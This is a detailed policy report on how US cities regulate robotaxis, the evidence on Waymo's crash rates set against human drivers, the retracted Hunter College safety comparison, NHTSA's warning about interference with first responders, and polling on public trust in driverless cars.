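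The Minneapolis robotaxi ordinance advanced from committee by 7 votes to 4, with two members absent, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). The council passed it on October 1, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. His spokesperson had already called it "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to preempt the city.

Frey was right that requiring a monitor was close to a ban, because a company that has to pay someone to sit in each car loses the main saving it hopes to make. Supporters saw the monitor partly as a way to keep people employed. As a safety rule, the requirement would have been less reliable than it sounds, because monitors can stop paying attention, as Uber's did in Tempe. The ordinance also would not have stopped a company from opening before October 2027 if state law allowed it.

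His warning about preemption had a recent precedent. In March 2024, the Minneapolis council overrode Frey's veto of a minimum pay rule for ride-hailing drivers, and Uber and Lyft threatened to leave the city. That May, the legislature still guaranteed drivers a statewide minimum but barred cities from setting their own. The council could lose control of robotaxis in the same way.

On October 15, the council tried to override the veto but got only seven of the nine votes it needed (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026). Wonsley promised to try again. The same week, St. Paul's council asked its planning commission to study AVs and suggest rules on safety, data sharing and worker protections.

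Minneapolis therefore has neither a ban nor a permit process. Waymo was still testing there in mid-October with people at the wheel, and had not said when it might carry passengers. The veto blocked a rule that would have made a driverless service impossible, but did not settle whether such a service is legal.

### Boston's hearings

At a hearing that lasted more than two hours on July 24, 2025, a Boston City Council committee questioned Waymo and city officials and heard from union leaders, drivers and disability advocates. Citizen Portal's *Boston committee opens review of autonomous vehicle operations* lists public safety, labor and data sharing as the committee's main concerns. Speakers also argued that Boston's narrow, irregular streets and many pedestrians and cyclists made it different from the places where Waymo already operated.

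Councilors then considered an ordinance that would have required a human safety operator in every AV and a study of AVs' effects before any commercial service could begin. The operator requirement resembles one that Minneapolis passed a year later, and it too would have ruled out robotaxis as companies run them elsewhere.

Boston still had no robotaxi service in the fall of 2026. Fischer and Reinstein described policymakers in major East Coast cities as cautious about safety, labor and congestion. Boston's council had raised similar issues a year earlier.

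### Which objections could more safety data answer?

Crash data can answer part of the safety objection. A large enough record from other cities is direct evidence on the question in Allen's bill of whether a company's cars were riskier than an average human driver. It is weaker evidence of how the cars would handle motorcades or Boston's street plan. A low crash rate also doesn't show whether cars will block an ambulance or pass a stopped school bus. A council worried about those problems would need counts of each kind of incident and records of how quickly the company fixed the cause.

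Local testing could fill some of the gap, but probably not as much as councils hope. If human drivers have about three injury crashes per million miles, average drivers would have had about one in the 300,000 miles that Waymo drove in Washington, so even a perfect record over that distance would prove little. A monitor was also on board to prevent mistakes. Washington kept asking for evidence that driverless cars could handle its streets while banning the driverless tests that could produce it. Both versions of Allen's bill would have fixed this by requiring DDOT to open a permit for driverless tests before accepting commercial applications.

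Allen's letter introducing the bill warned that robotaxis could add to congestion, compete for curb space and draw riders away from transit. To judge these risks, a city needs to know how far the cars travel empty, where they stop and what trips they replace. Companies hold most of this information, and a safety report need not include any of it. The high share of empty miles in Waymo's California service supports the concern about traffic, but it doesn't show how much the cars slowed other people's trips.

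Both sides used accessibility as an argument. Blind travelers such as Salisbury could benefit at once, because a robotaxi has no driver to turn away a guide dog. For people who use wheelchairs, crash rates are irrelevant if no vehicle they can enter is available. Allen's revision would have required companies to start adding accessible cars by 2032 and reach a 20 percent share by 2034. A city could check compliance by counting vehicles and comparing waiting times.

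Some opponents distrusted the companies. Wonsley spoke of holding "big tech accountable", and residents in Washington worried about what the cameras recorded. More safety data from Waymo is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that Waymo reports honestly. Data that an independent body collects or audits might be more persuasive, and addressing privacy concerns would require enforceable limits on what a company may keep and share. New York's experience with Tesla and Waymo also does not encourage companies to be open, since the one that filed reports and attended meetings ended up no closer to launching.

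Safety data cannot address the most consistent objection, which was about jobs. Evidence of how robotaxis affect drivers' work and pay is still thin. Gridwise Analytics, which tracks gig work, found that Uber and Lyft trips in Los Angeles fell 9.7 percent between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with 2.6 percent nationally, according to Velazquez. Robotaxis may account for some of the difference, but Los Angeles also had major wildfires and other disruptions that year.

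Better employment data would help a city decide how much to spend on retraining or how fast to let fleets grow, but it would not settle whether a council should keep out a safer service to protect drivers' incomes. If anything, a better safety record threatens those incomes more, because more passengers will choose the robotaxi.

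## What does the safety record show, and what is left for a city to check?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and researchers outside the company have found similar results. There is less evidence on deaths, and no other robotaxi company publishes enough data for anyone to calculate its crash rate. Crash statistics also don't cover most of what fire chiefs and transit agencies complain about.

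### Waymo's own figures

Waymo regularly updates a public comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million miles in five areas with no human driver in the car. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which makes its own rate 82 percent lower. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused and injuries to people outside the Waymo car.

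Waymo estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of injury crashes.

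| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human estimate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between these areas than the estimated rate for human drivers. Waymo has slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its improvement over human drivers looks bigger in San Francisco because the human estimate is more than three times as high there. A new city therefore can't assume it would get the 82 percent reduction.

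Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 percent fewer than the 58 Waymo would have expected from human drivers. Waymo confirms these crashes from police reports and leaves out any whose report it doesn't yet have, so the 3 could rise.

The largest improvement was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most such crashes another driver hits the Waymo.

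### An independent count

For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which auto insurers fund, read the crash reports that NHTSA requires from AV companies. They judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A fair comparison with human drivers needed this step because companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported.

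Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes examined, from July 2021 to December 2024, passed this test. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles of driving. The comparison group was human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. The 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for chance in a small number of crashes, was 60 to 75 percent. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, with an interval of 68 to 89 percent. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own, even though the researchers did not adjust for crashes that human drivers fail to report.

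The results for single cities are less reliable. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but that figure was based on only two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, and the table shows a much better result. There were also too few crashes with cyclists, only three, to show whether Waymo did better or worse than people. Waymo's larger count includes 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with an expected 65.

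The San Francisco results are more puzzling. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 percent there for all crashes, and their published rates imply a reduction of about 76 percent for injury crashes. Waymo reports 90 percent. The main reason for the difference is probably the choice of human drivers for comparison. The IIHS team used drivers from the whole urbanized area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo weights its estimate for human drivers toward the streets its cars use most. Waymo's approach is better for comparing its cars with human drivers on those streets, but the result depends on a model of where crashes happen.

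### Insurance claims

Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. The study covered San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population.

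Part of that gap could come from Waymo's cars being newer than the average car on the road, so the study also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids. The reductions hardly changed, at 86 and 90 percent, which suggests that the cars' age explains very little of the result.

### Where the comparison could mislead

Waymo's analysis raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, which favors Waymo. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower, compared with 82 percent with the correction. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, and its rates for both are still far below the human rates.

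Empty cars make injury rates harder to compare. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that the IIHS team counted, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect across all companies. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes, compared with 66 percent of the human ones. When the robotaxi had passengers, the share rose to 44 percent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human crashes.

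Jang compared how severe crashes were once they had happened, whereas Waymo's 82 percent refers to how much less often injury crashes happen, so Jang's result does not mean that 42 percent of Waymo's safety advantage disappears. Waymo's airbag figures also strengthen its case. Its airbags go off in a hard enough crash whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 percent less frequent.

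The human drivers in these comparisons include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, which makes them the right group for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. Washington's failed bill set a higher standard, a driver of average competence, who presumably crashes less than the average for a population that includes drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the human rate does not by itself make a service safe.

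Anyone can download Waymo's data and repeat its analysis, so company authorship matters less than critics sometimes suggest. Waymo's scientists published an earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. But Waymo supplies the mileage for every version, including the IIHS study. Companies also write the crash descriptions that researchers rely on. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions, and its classifications tended to follow the company's framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the AV had hit the other party, but the model classified only 7 of them that way.

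Public data is not enough to check some safety claims. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said it had estimated from a computer model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. The estimate may be correct, but an outsider would need the car's recordings and the model to confirm it.

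### Tesla, Zoox and the missing mileage

A city can learn little from this evidence about companies other than Waymo. The crash reports that passed the IIHS test included 50 from Cruise, 10 from Zoox and 10 from all the remaining companies combined, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). These companies did not publish the driverless mileage needed to turn the counts into rates, so a city cannot tell from the counts how safe their cars are.

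Jang tried to work around the gap by studying what kinds of crashes AVs have, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the AV seldom hit the other car from behind. Excluding the largest operator gave a similar result, but left so few crashes that the result was very imprecise. Jang's comparison with human drivers also ended in 2024, before Tesla's robotaxi service opened.

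Tesla's 14 reported crashes in Austin have the same problem. Tesla's own data may also be incomplete. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that Tesla may receive no data from a crash violent enough to destroy the car's communications equipment. The letter was about Tesla's driver-assistance software, so it is not direct evidence about the robotaxis, but a city that is offered Tesla's statistics could ask how the company collects them.

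Companies have also told the public little about the people who help their cars remotely. After an investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators" and asked NHTSA to investigate. Crash rates already reflect any benefit from these staff, but a city would still want to know what happens to the cars when the staff are overloaded, as they were during San Francisco's 2025 power outage.

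The IIHS team recommends that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless miles from supervised ones. The federal crash-reporting order does not require companies to report mileage, so Waymo could stop publishing its own at any time.

### The Hunter College retraction

Critics in New York argued that Waymo should instead have to be safer than professional drivers, because robotaxis would compete with taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. In July 2026, the advocacy group Open Plans and a Hunter College research program led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, published a comparison of Waymo with New York's for-hire fleet. They claimed that Waymo's cars had crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times the fleet's rate, according to *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026).

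The claim depended on three Waymo crashes over about 220 million miles nationwide, compared with 16 such crashes over 1.75 billion miles for New York's for-hire cars in 2025. With two Waymo crashes instead of three, the rates would have been about equal. The report's confidence intervals overlapped, and its authors acknowledged that the data could not rule out a comparable rate.

In one of the three crashes, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla with a human driver hit the line of stopped cars at 98 miles per hour. The crash killed someone in another car, which was pushed into the Waymo (Miller 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Including this crash was legitimate, since human crash counts also include cars that other people hit. But with only three crashes, a single one greatly affects the rate.

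The definitions of serious injury did not match either. City Journal, a magazine that supports robotaxis in New York, explained that the city's taxi regulator counts only injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause lasting disability. For the city's other drivers, the report used a much broader definition that included fractures and concussions. Its figures work out to 13 serious crashes per fatal crash for all New York drivers, but about one for professional drivers. City Journal estimated that the for-hire fleet would have had about 190 serious crashes under the broader definition. The estimate is rough because it assumes that professional drivers have the same ratio of serious to fatal crashes as everyone else.

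The researchers retracted the safety analysis within weeks, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. Their revised version found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). The original had found about 67 percent fewer injury crashes, but that finding got much less attention than the claim about deaths and serious injuries.

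The revised version of Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* describes Waymo's record as encouraging but still calls for more miles in more conditions. It also still recommends requiring companies to compare themselves with for-hire drivers before getting a license. That is reasonable, though for-hire drivers may set a lower standard than the report suggests. City Journal noted that in the original report, Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than New York drivers in general.

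### Would the record hold in another city?

When the Hunter report came out, Waymo objected to using its results in one place to predict its safety in another. The same objection applies to the corrected figures, which still compare Waymo's driving in other cities with human driving in New York. Teoh and colleagues also say their results may not apply where Waymo has not yet opened.

Schwartz and his colleague Kelly McGuinness argued in Streetsblog (2026) that existing services ran in good weather, on well-defined roads, in low-density areas with few pedestrians. This describes much of Phoenix but not San Francisco, where Waymo has driven more than 82 million miles. San Francisco has hills and crowded downtown streets, so its record is more relevant to New York or Boston than Phoenix's.

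None of the five areas in Waymo's analysis, including San Francisco, gets much snow, which can cover the lane markings and curbs recorded in a car's map. Denver, one of Waymo's newest markets, may provide some of the first evidence of how the cars handle snow this winter. Until then, a city like Minneapolis has almost no public data on robotaxi crashes for the months when its streets are most dangerous.

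Cities also differ in how people would travel without robotaxis. Schwartz and McGuinness estimated that even AVs with 90 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would have about 65 crash deaths per 100 billion passenger miles, compared with 30 for public transit. Robotaxis therefore probably make people safer when they replace car trips, but may make them less safe when they replace subway trips.

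In its five areas, Waymo has about 18 percent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. At that rate, a fleet would reduce injury crashes if every 100 miles it drove, including empty ones, replaced more than roughly 18 miles of average human driving. This seems likely in most American cities, but less certain where many passengers would otherwise have taken a train. Crash rates per mile also cannot show whether a city's total injuries are falling. When Streetsblog asked a Waymo manager whether the service had brought any city closer to ending traffic deaths, he talked about getting people out of their own cars.

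### How long would it take to prove fewer deaths?

A city that wanted local proof that robotaxis have a lower death rate than human drivers would have to wait decades. If a fleet were as dangerous as human drivers, with a death rate of r per mile, its chance of driving m miles without a death would be e^(−rm). That chance falls to 5 percent when r times m is about 3, so a fleet must drive about 3 ÷ r miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below the human one.

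At 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, that comes to about 238 million miles. A fleet of 200 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, covers about 11 million miles a year and would need almost 22 years to reach that total. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the national rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. The fleet would need about 25 years at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one.

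The national rate includes freeways and rural roads, so it isn't ideal for judging a city fleet. In the IIHS data, human drivers on urban streets were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, as researchers do for Waymo. Using that rate, the city would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, which would still take more than 12 years.

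Even Waymo's national record does not meet the condition of zero deaths. Two of the three serious crashes in the Hunter report were fatal. One was the San Francisco pileup, and in the other a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and another vehicle then struck him. City Journal reported that Waymo was not blamed for either. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over the same 220 million miles. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 14 percent of the time, so Waymo's result could still be luck. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

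In a third case, in August 2026, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in Dallas and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the robotaxi as not at fault. Each death raises the distance needed for proof, regardless of who caused it. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 with one death and 6.3 with two.

A city could learn much sooner from injury crashes. In three months, the same 200 cars would drive about 2.7 million miles. At the average rates in Waymo's analysis, human drivers would have about ten injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about two. A city could see a difference that large within the first year if the company shared its mileage and the city had a good estimate of the human injury crash rate on its own streets.

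### Problems that show up within weeks

Street disruption is easier to study than deaths because it happens much more often. The 55 cases of interference that San Francisco's fire chief reported in August 2023 came to nearly two a week. By the same formula, with weeks in place of miles, two weeks without a case would have been fairly strong evidence that the rate had fallen.

Waymo's crash figures don't show how often stopped robotaxis block traffic, because they include a stopped robotaxi only if a collision follows. But a city already has many of the records it needs. Fire dispatchers know when a crew had to take another route, and bus location data can show how long a stalled car held up a line. In Austin, school-bus cameras showed within about two weeks that Waymo's promised fix had not worked.

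Without mileage figures, a city can't turn these counts into rates, but it can still time how long a car stays in the way after a firefighter calls the company, or check whether the same mistake happens again at the same intersection.

A city also can't learn much about rare emergencies from a few uneventful weeks. Counting stalls in the fall of 2025 would not have predicted what happened in San Francisco's power outage that December, and the software fault behind the Cruise crash would have been almost impossible to find by counting ordinary trips.

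### The federal warning on emergency responders

The federal government treats disruption as a safety problem too. In a July 8, 2026 letter to AV developers, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that a car that can't safely deal with emergency crews "is a danger to the general public".

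Morrison also rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency", meaning the system can't do something it needs to do. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss a blocked fire engine as a minor inconvenience outweighed by its low crash rate. San Francisco's fire chief had made much the same point three years earlier.

In its letter about autonomous vehicles interfering with first responders, NHTSA said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions. It said it would use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns, but it set no maximum number of incidents and no test that a car had to pass. The letter was less strict than the headline of *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026), where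 the end of July was the deadline for fixing the problem.

Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill in late July that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how AVs interact with emergency crews, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. The letter included no company names or incident counts, so a city considering a new service would learn more by asking fire departments in Austin and San Francisco for their logs.

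## Has the rollout made people trust robotaxis more or less?

San Francisco voters came to support robotaxis by a wide margin as the service grew there. Most Americans remain wary, and national opinion has changed little since late 2024. People who live near a service or have used one are more favorable than others. Many of them probably felt that way before the cars arrived, so the polls can't show how much of the difference came from experience.

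### Four things that polls call trust

Someone who "trusts" robotaxis may believe they are safe, want to ride in one, want the law to allow them, or have confidence in the company and its regulators. Responses on these points can differ widely even within a single poll. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) surveyed 1,112 adult citizens online from May 1 to 5. Only 7 percent thought a driverless car was currently safer to ride in than a car driven by an average person, while 65 percent thought the human-driven car was safer. Yet 36 percent had ridden in a driverless car or would want to. Thirty-one percent favored allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town, and 51 percent were opposed.

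Many people would therefore ride in a robotaxi that they don't consider safer. When YouGov asked about the advantages of robotaxis over taxis with human drivers, 45 percent chose not having to tip, 40 percent chose availability at all hours, and only 17 percent chose fewer accidents.

Safety can also mean protection from harassment or crime. The University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026) questioned 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May. Among women, 21 percent rated driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13 percent for Uber and Lyft. But only 9 percent of all residents rated autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any kind of transportation in the survey. The figure for Uber and Lyft was 12 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

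People can also oppose robotaxis without fearing them. In YouGov's May poll, 59 percent named job losses as a disadvantage, the same share that named technical malfunctions. In a 2021 survey of 4,631 adults reported by KPBS, about 85 percent expected driverless cars to cause job losses. Few Americans could hail a robotaxi at the time.

Pollsters have paid least attention to trust in companies and regulators. In a separate survey of 1,002 adults, YouGov found that 74 percent trusted driverless taxis "not very much" or "not at all", but the question was about the taxis, not Waymo or any state agency. In May, 71 percent wanted more regulation of driverless cars. Some may distrust the companies and others may distrust the current rules, but the question does not distinguish between the two groups.

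### National opinion since 2018

*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23. The survey asked, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" and had a margin of error of 1.6 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Seventy-one percent answered "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, and 7 percent were extremely or very comfortable.

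In the 2021 data that KPBS described, which also came from Pew's panel, about 62 percent said they would not want to ride. Someone can be uncomfortable with the idea of a driverless car and still want to try one, so the nine-point difference between the two numbers doesn't show that reluctance rose.

AAA, the motoring club, has surveyed Americans about their fear of self-driving cars for years. Teslarati (2024) gave the results for 2021 to 2024, and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reported those of the next survey. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* covered AAA's figures on trust, which came from a sample of 888 adults, and also reported that 53 percent of drivers would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. According to the Miami Herald, the pollster Gallup has asked since 2018 whether people consider driverless vehicles the safest option. YouGov's late 2024 figures come from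 *Americans warm to driverless cars though skepticism remains*, and its 2025 figures come from two polls, one on enthusiasm and one on expected effects.

| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AAA: afraid of self-driving cars | 54% (2021), 55% (2022), 68% (2023), 66% (2024) | 61% (2025) |
| AAA: would trust one | 15% (2022), 9% (2024) | 13% (2025) |
| Gallup: driverless vehicles are safest | 18% (2018) | 13% (2025) |
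| YouGov: enthusiastic about their development | 35% (late 2024), 26% (2025) | 32% (May 2026) |
| YouGov: good for road safety | 19% (2025) | 28% (May 2026) |
| YouGov: allow driverless taxis in own city | 32% (late 2024) | 31% (May 2026) |

Fear jumped in 2023 and has only partly fallen back since. YouGov's results have recovered from a low point in 2025, and the rise in the share of people expecting safer roads is too large to be sampling error alone. Support for allowing the taxis did not change, so people seem more hopeful about what the technology will do but no more willing to have it in their own town.

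*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell between 2019 and 2025, while comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose. A general suspicion of automation would not explain this difference. However, the researchers asked about Level 5 vehicles, which could drive anywhere in any conditions. Today's robotaxis are Level 4, and the public may not know the difference between the two levels.

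### People who live near a service, and people who have used one

Researchers at the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research project, surveyed more than 3,000 people about robotaxis. Kothari reported in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that 52 percent of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. About 30 percent of parents in Waymo areas would let their children ride, compared with 12 percent of parents elsewhere. The survey was taken only once, so despite the headline, it can't show whether attitudes have warmed.

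YouGov's May poll gives a rougher comparison by region.

| Region | Say driverless taxis run in their town | Would allow them | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 8% | 24% | 61% |
| Midwest | 11% | 31% | 49% |
| South | 20% | 30% | 53% |
| West | 31% | 38% | 42% |

The West has the most robotaxis and the most support, and the Northeast has the least of both. But support in the South, with Waymo services across Texas and Florida and in Atlanta and Nashville, is much like support in the Midwest, which had almost no robotaxis. The samples are small, and the Northeast figures could be off by about nine points. Some people are also mistaken about what runs in their town. Waymo had no service in the Northeast, so the 8 percent may have been thinking of its test cars.

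The gap between riders and non-riders is much wider. Bishop reported that 40 percent of riders would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, found a similar gap in a survey of 8,567 adults from February and March 2026. Nearly 72 percent of past riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of people who had never ridden.

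Even the number of people who have ridden in a driverless car is hard to measure. Pew found 5 percent, Batur and Pendyala 7 percent, and Gallup about 10 percent. Pew asked whether people "ever ride" in one, and someone who tried one on vacation might say no. Other respondents may count a trip in a friend's Tesla with driver assistance on.

### Why the gap does not prove that riding builds trust

People who already like the idea of a robotaxi are more likely to ride in one, which could help explain why riders are more comfortable than non-riders in Batur and Pendyala's figures. If 7 percent of adults have ridden and 72 percent of those are comfortable, then comfortable riders make up about 5 percent of all adults. Comfortable people who haven't ridden make up about 19.5 percent. Roughly one in five comfortable adults has taken a ride, compared with about one in 38 of the rest.

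Even if riding changed nobody's mind, the whole gap would still appear if comfortable people were about eight times as likely as others to take a ride. Differences of that size are common in the same survey. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college or an associate degree.

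Riding in a robotaxi probably reassures some people, since an uneventful trip is good evidence against the fear that the car will drive erratically, but the surveys can't show how many.

Comparing Waymo's markets with everywhere else has a similar problem, because companies generally open in big cities and the comparison is therefore partly between city people and country people. In late 2024, when Waymo served only a few big cities, YouGov found 40 percent support for driverless taxis among city residents nationwide and 24 percent in rural areas. In July 2025, Marist Poll found that 31 percent of people in big cities were very likely to try one, compared with 13 percent in small cities and 9 percent in rural areas.

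New York is a very big city with no robotaxi service. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report surveyed 500 residents there from January 13 to 19 (City & State, *Poll*, 2026). Thirty-four percent thought self-driving taxis should be legal, the same share as in all the places without Waymo, and 45 percent thought they should be illegal. So living in a big city can't by itself explain the 52 percent in Waymo's areas. But New York also has subways and a large, organized taxi workforce, which may make its residents harder to win over.

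Public opinion also affects where robotaxis launch. In February 2026, New York's governor dropped her plan for robotaxi pilots outside New York City, soon after a Siena poll found self-driving cars deeply unpopular in the state, according to WSHU's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026). If robotaxis launch mainly where people don't object, surveys will show more support in the cities that have them, whether or not the service has changed anyone's opinion.

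Robotaxis could also raise local support without the change showing up nationally. If the arrival of a service raised support by 18 points, the full gap between Waymo's areas and the rest of the country, the national effect would still be small. About 19 percent of Americans told YouGov that driverless taxis run in their town, so national support would rise by only 3.4 points, which is less than the poll's margin of error.

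A better study would survey the same people before a service opens and a year later, and do the same in a similar city with no service. A company could also offer free rides to a random half of a group, then compare trust among everyone offered a ride, including those who declined, with trust among everyone else. None of these surveys did either. Pew and LABarometer both use standing panels, so they could survey the same people again as services open in more cities.

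### San Francisco, before and after

The best evidence that opinion improved with experience comes from two San Francisco polls published by GrowSF, a local political group. Pollsters asked voters whether they supported "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and carry passengers. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) gives the results.

| | September 2023 | July 2025 |
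|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

Total support rose from 44 to 67 percent. The 2025 poll surveyed 802 voters by phone and online, in English and Chinese. Its margin of error was 3.5 points, so sampling error can't account for the 23-point rise. Supporters gave their reasons in their own words, and the most common was that the cars were safer than human drivers.

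GrowSF is not neutral. It announced the result under the title *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), though 29 percent of voters were still opposed. But the poll question is fair, and bias could have produced the trend only if it had grown much stronger between the two polls.

National opinion of robotaxis was also improving during part of the same period, so opinion in San Francisco might have improved somewhat even without more robotaxis. But the national trend can't explain most of the change. National support for local driverless taxis was only 32 percent in late 2024, so it would have had to start at about 9 percent to rise as much as support in San Francisco did.

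The service also changed. In September 2023 voters were judging both Cruise and Waymo, weeks after the state had approved their expansion over the city's objections. By July 2025 Cruise was gone and anyone could hail a Waymo. Voters may have come to trust driverless cars in general, or they may have thought the worse company had left.

Respondents to a later San Francisco Chronicle poll were less enthusiastic. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reported that 42 percent of 1,077 registered voters called self-driving cars a good thing, 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings. This doesn't mean support fell from the 67 percent in GrowSF's poll, because GrowSF didn't offer mixed feelings as an answer, and someone with mixed feelings may still want the cars to be legal.

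Results from Los Angeles suggest that San Francisco may not be typical. Waymo has its second-largest fleet in Los Angeles, yet only 5 percent of county residents said in the LABarometer survey that they had used a driverless service in the past year, compared with 28 percent for Uber or Lyft. Nine percent considered the cars safe from accidents, which suggests that seeing them in traffic every day isn't enough to make people trust them. But the survey didn't cover whether robotaxis should be allowed, so support for them may be higher than confidence in their safety.

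### Did opinion fall after the crashes?

Trust in self-driving cars probably fell after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018. Hawkins reported in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that the share of drivers telling AAA they would be too afraid to ride rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent. Several well-publicized crashes, two of them fatal, happened between the two polls, so the increase can't be attributed to Tempe alone. Bay Area residents had also become slightly less favorable toward self-driving cars, according to Government Technology's *Poll Finds San Francisco Bay Area Residents Support Smart Traffic Lights*, which covered a 2018 survey.

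By 2021, the share of AAA's respondents who said they were afraid had fallen to 54 percent. The shock may have worn off within three years, but a change in how AAA offered the choice between "afraid" and "unsure" could also have lowered the number.

Fear of self-driving cars rose in AAA's surveys before the Cruise crash, from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said the decline in trust was larger than his team had expected. AAA surveys early in the year, and the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. In 2024, in the first survey after the crash, fear was slightly lower, at 66 percent.

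GrowSF blames high-profile incidents, particularly with Cruise, for some of San Francisco's early skepticism. The stalls and the fire truck collision of August 2023 may have contributed, but the dragging can't have contributed to the 51 percent opposition in GrowSF's first poll, because it happened after the poll.

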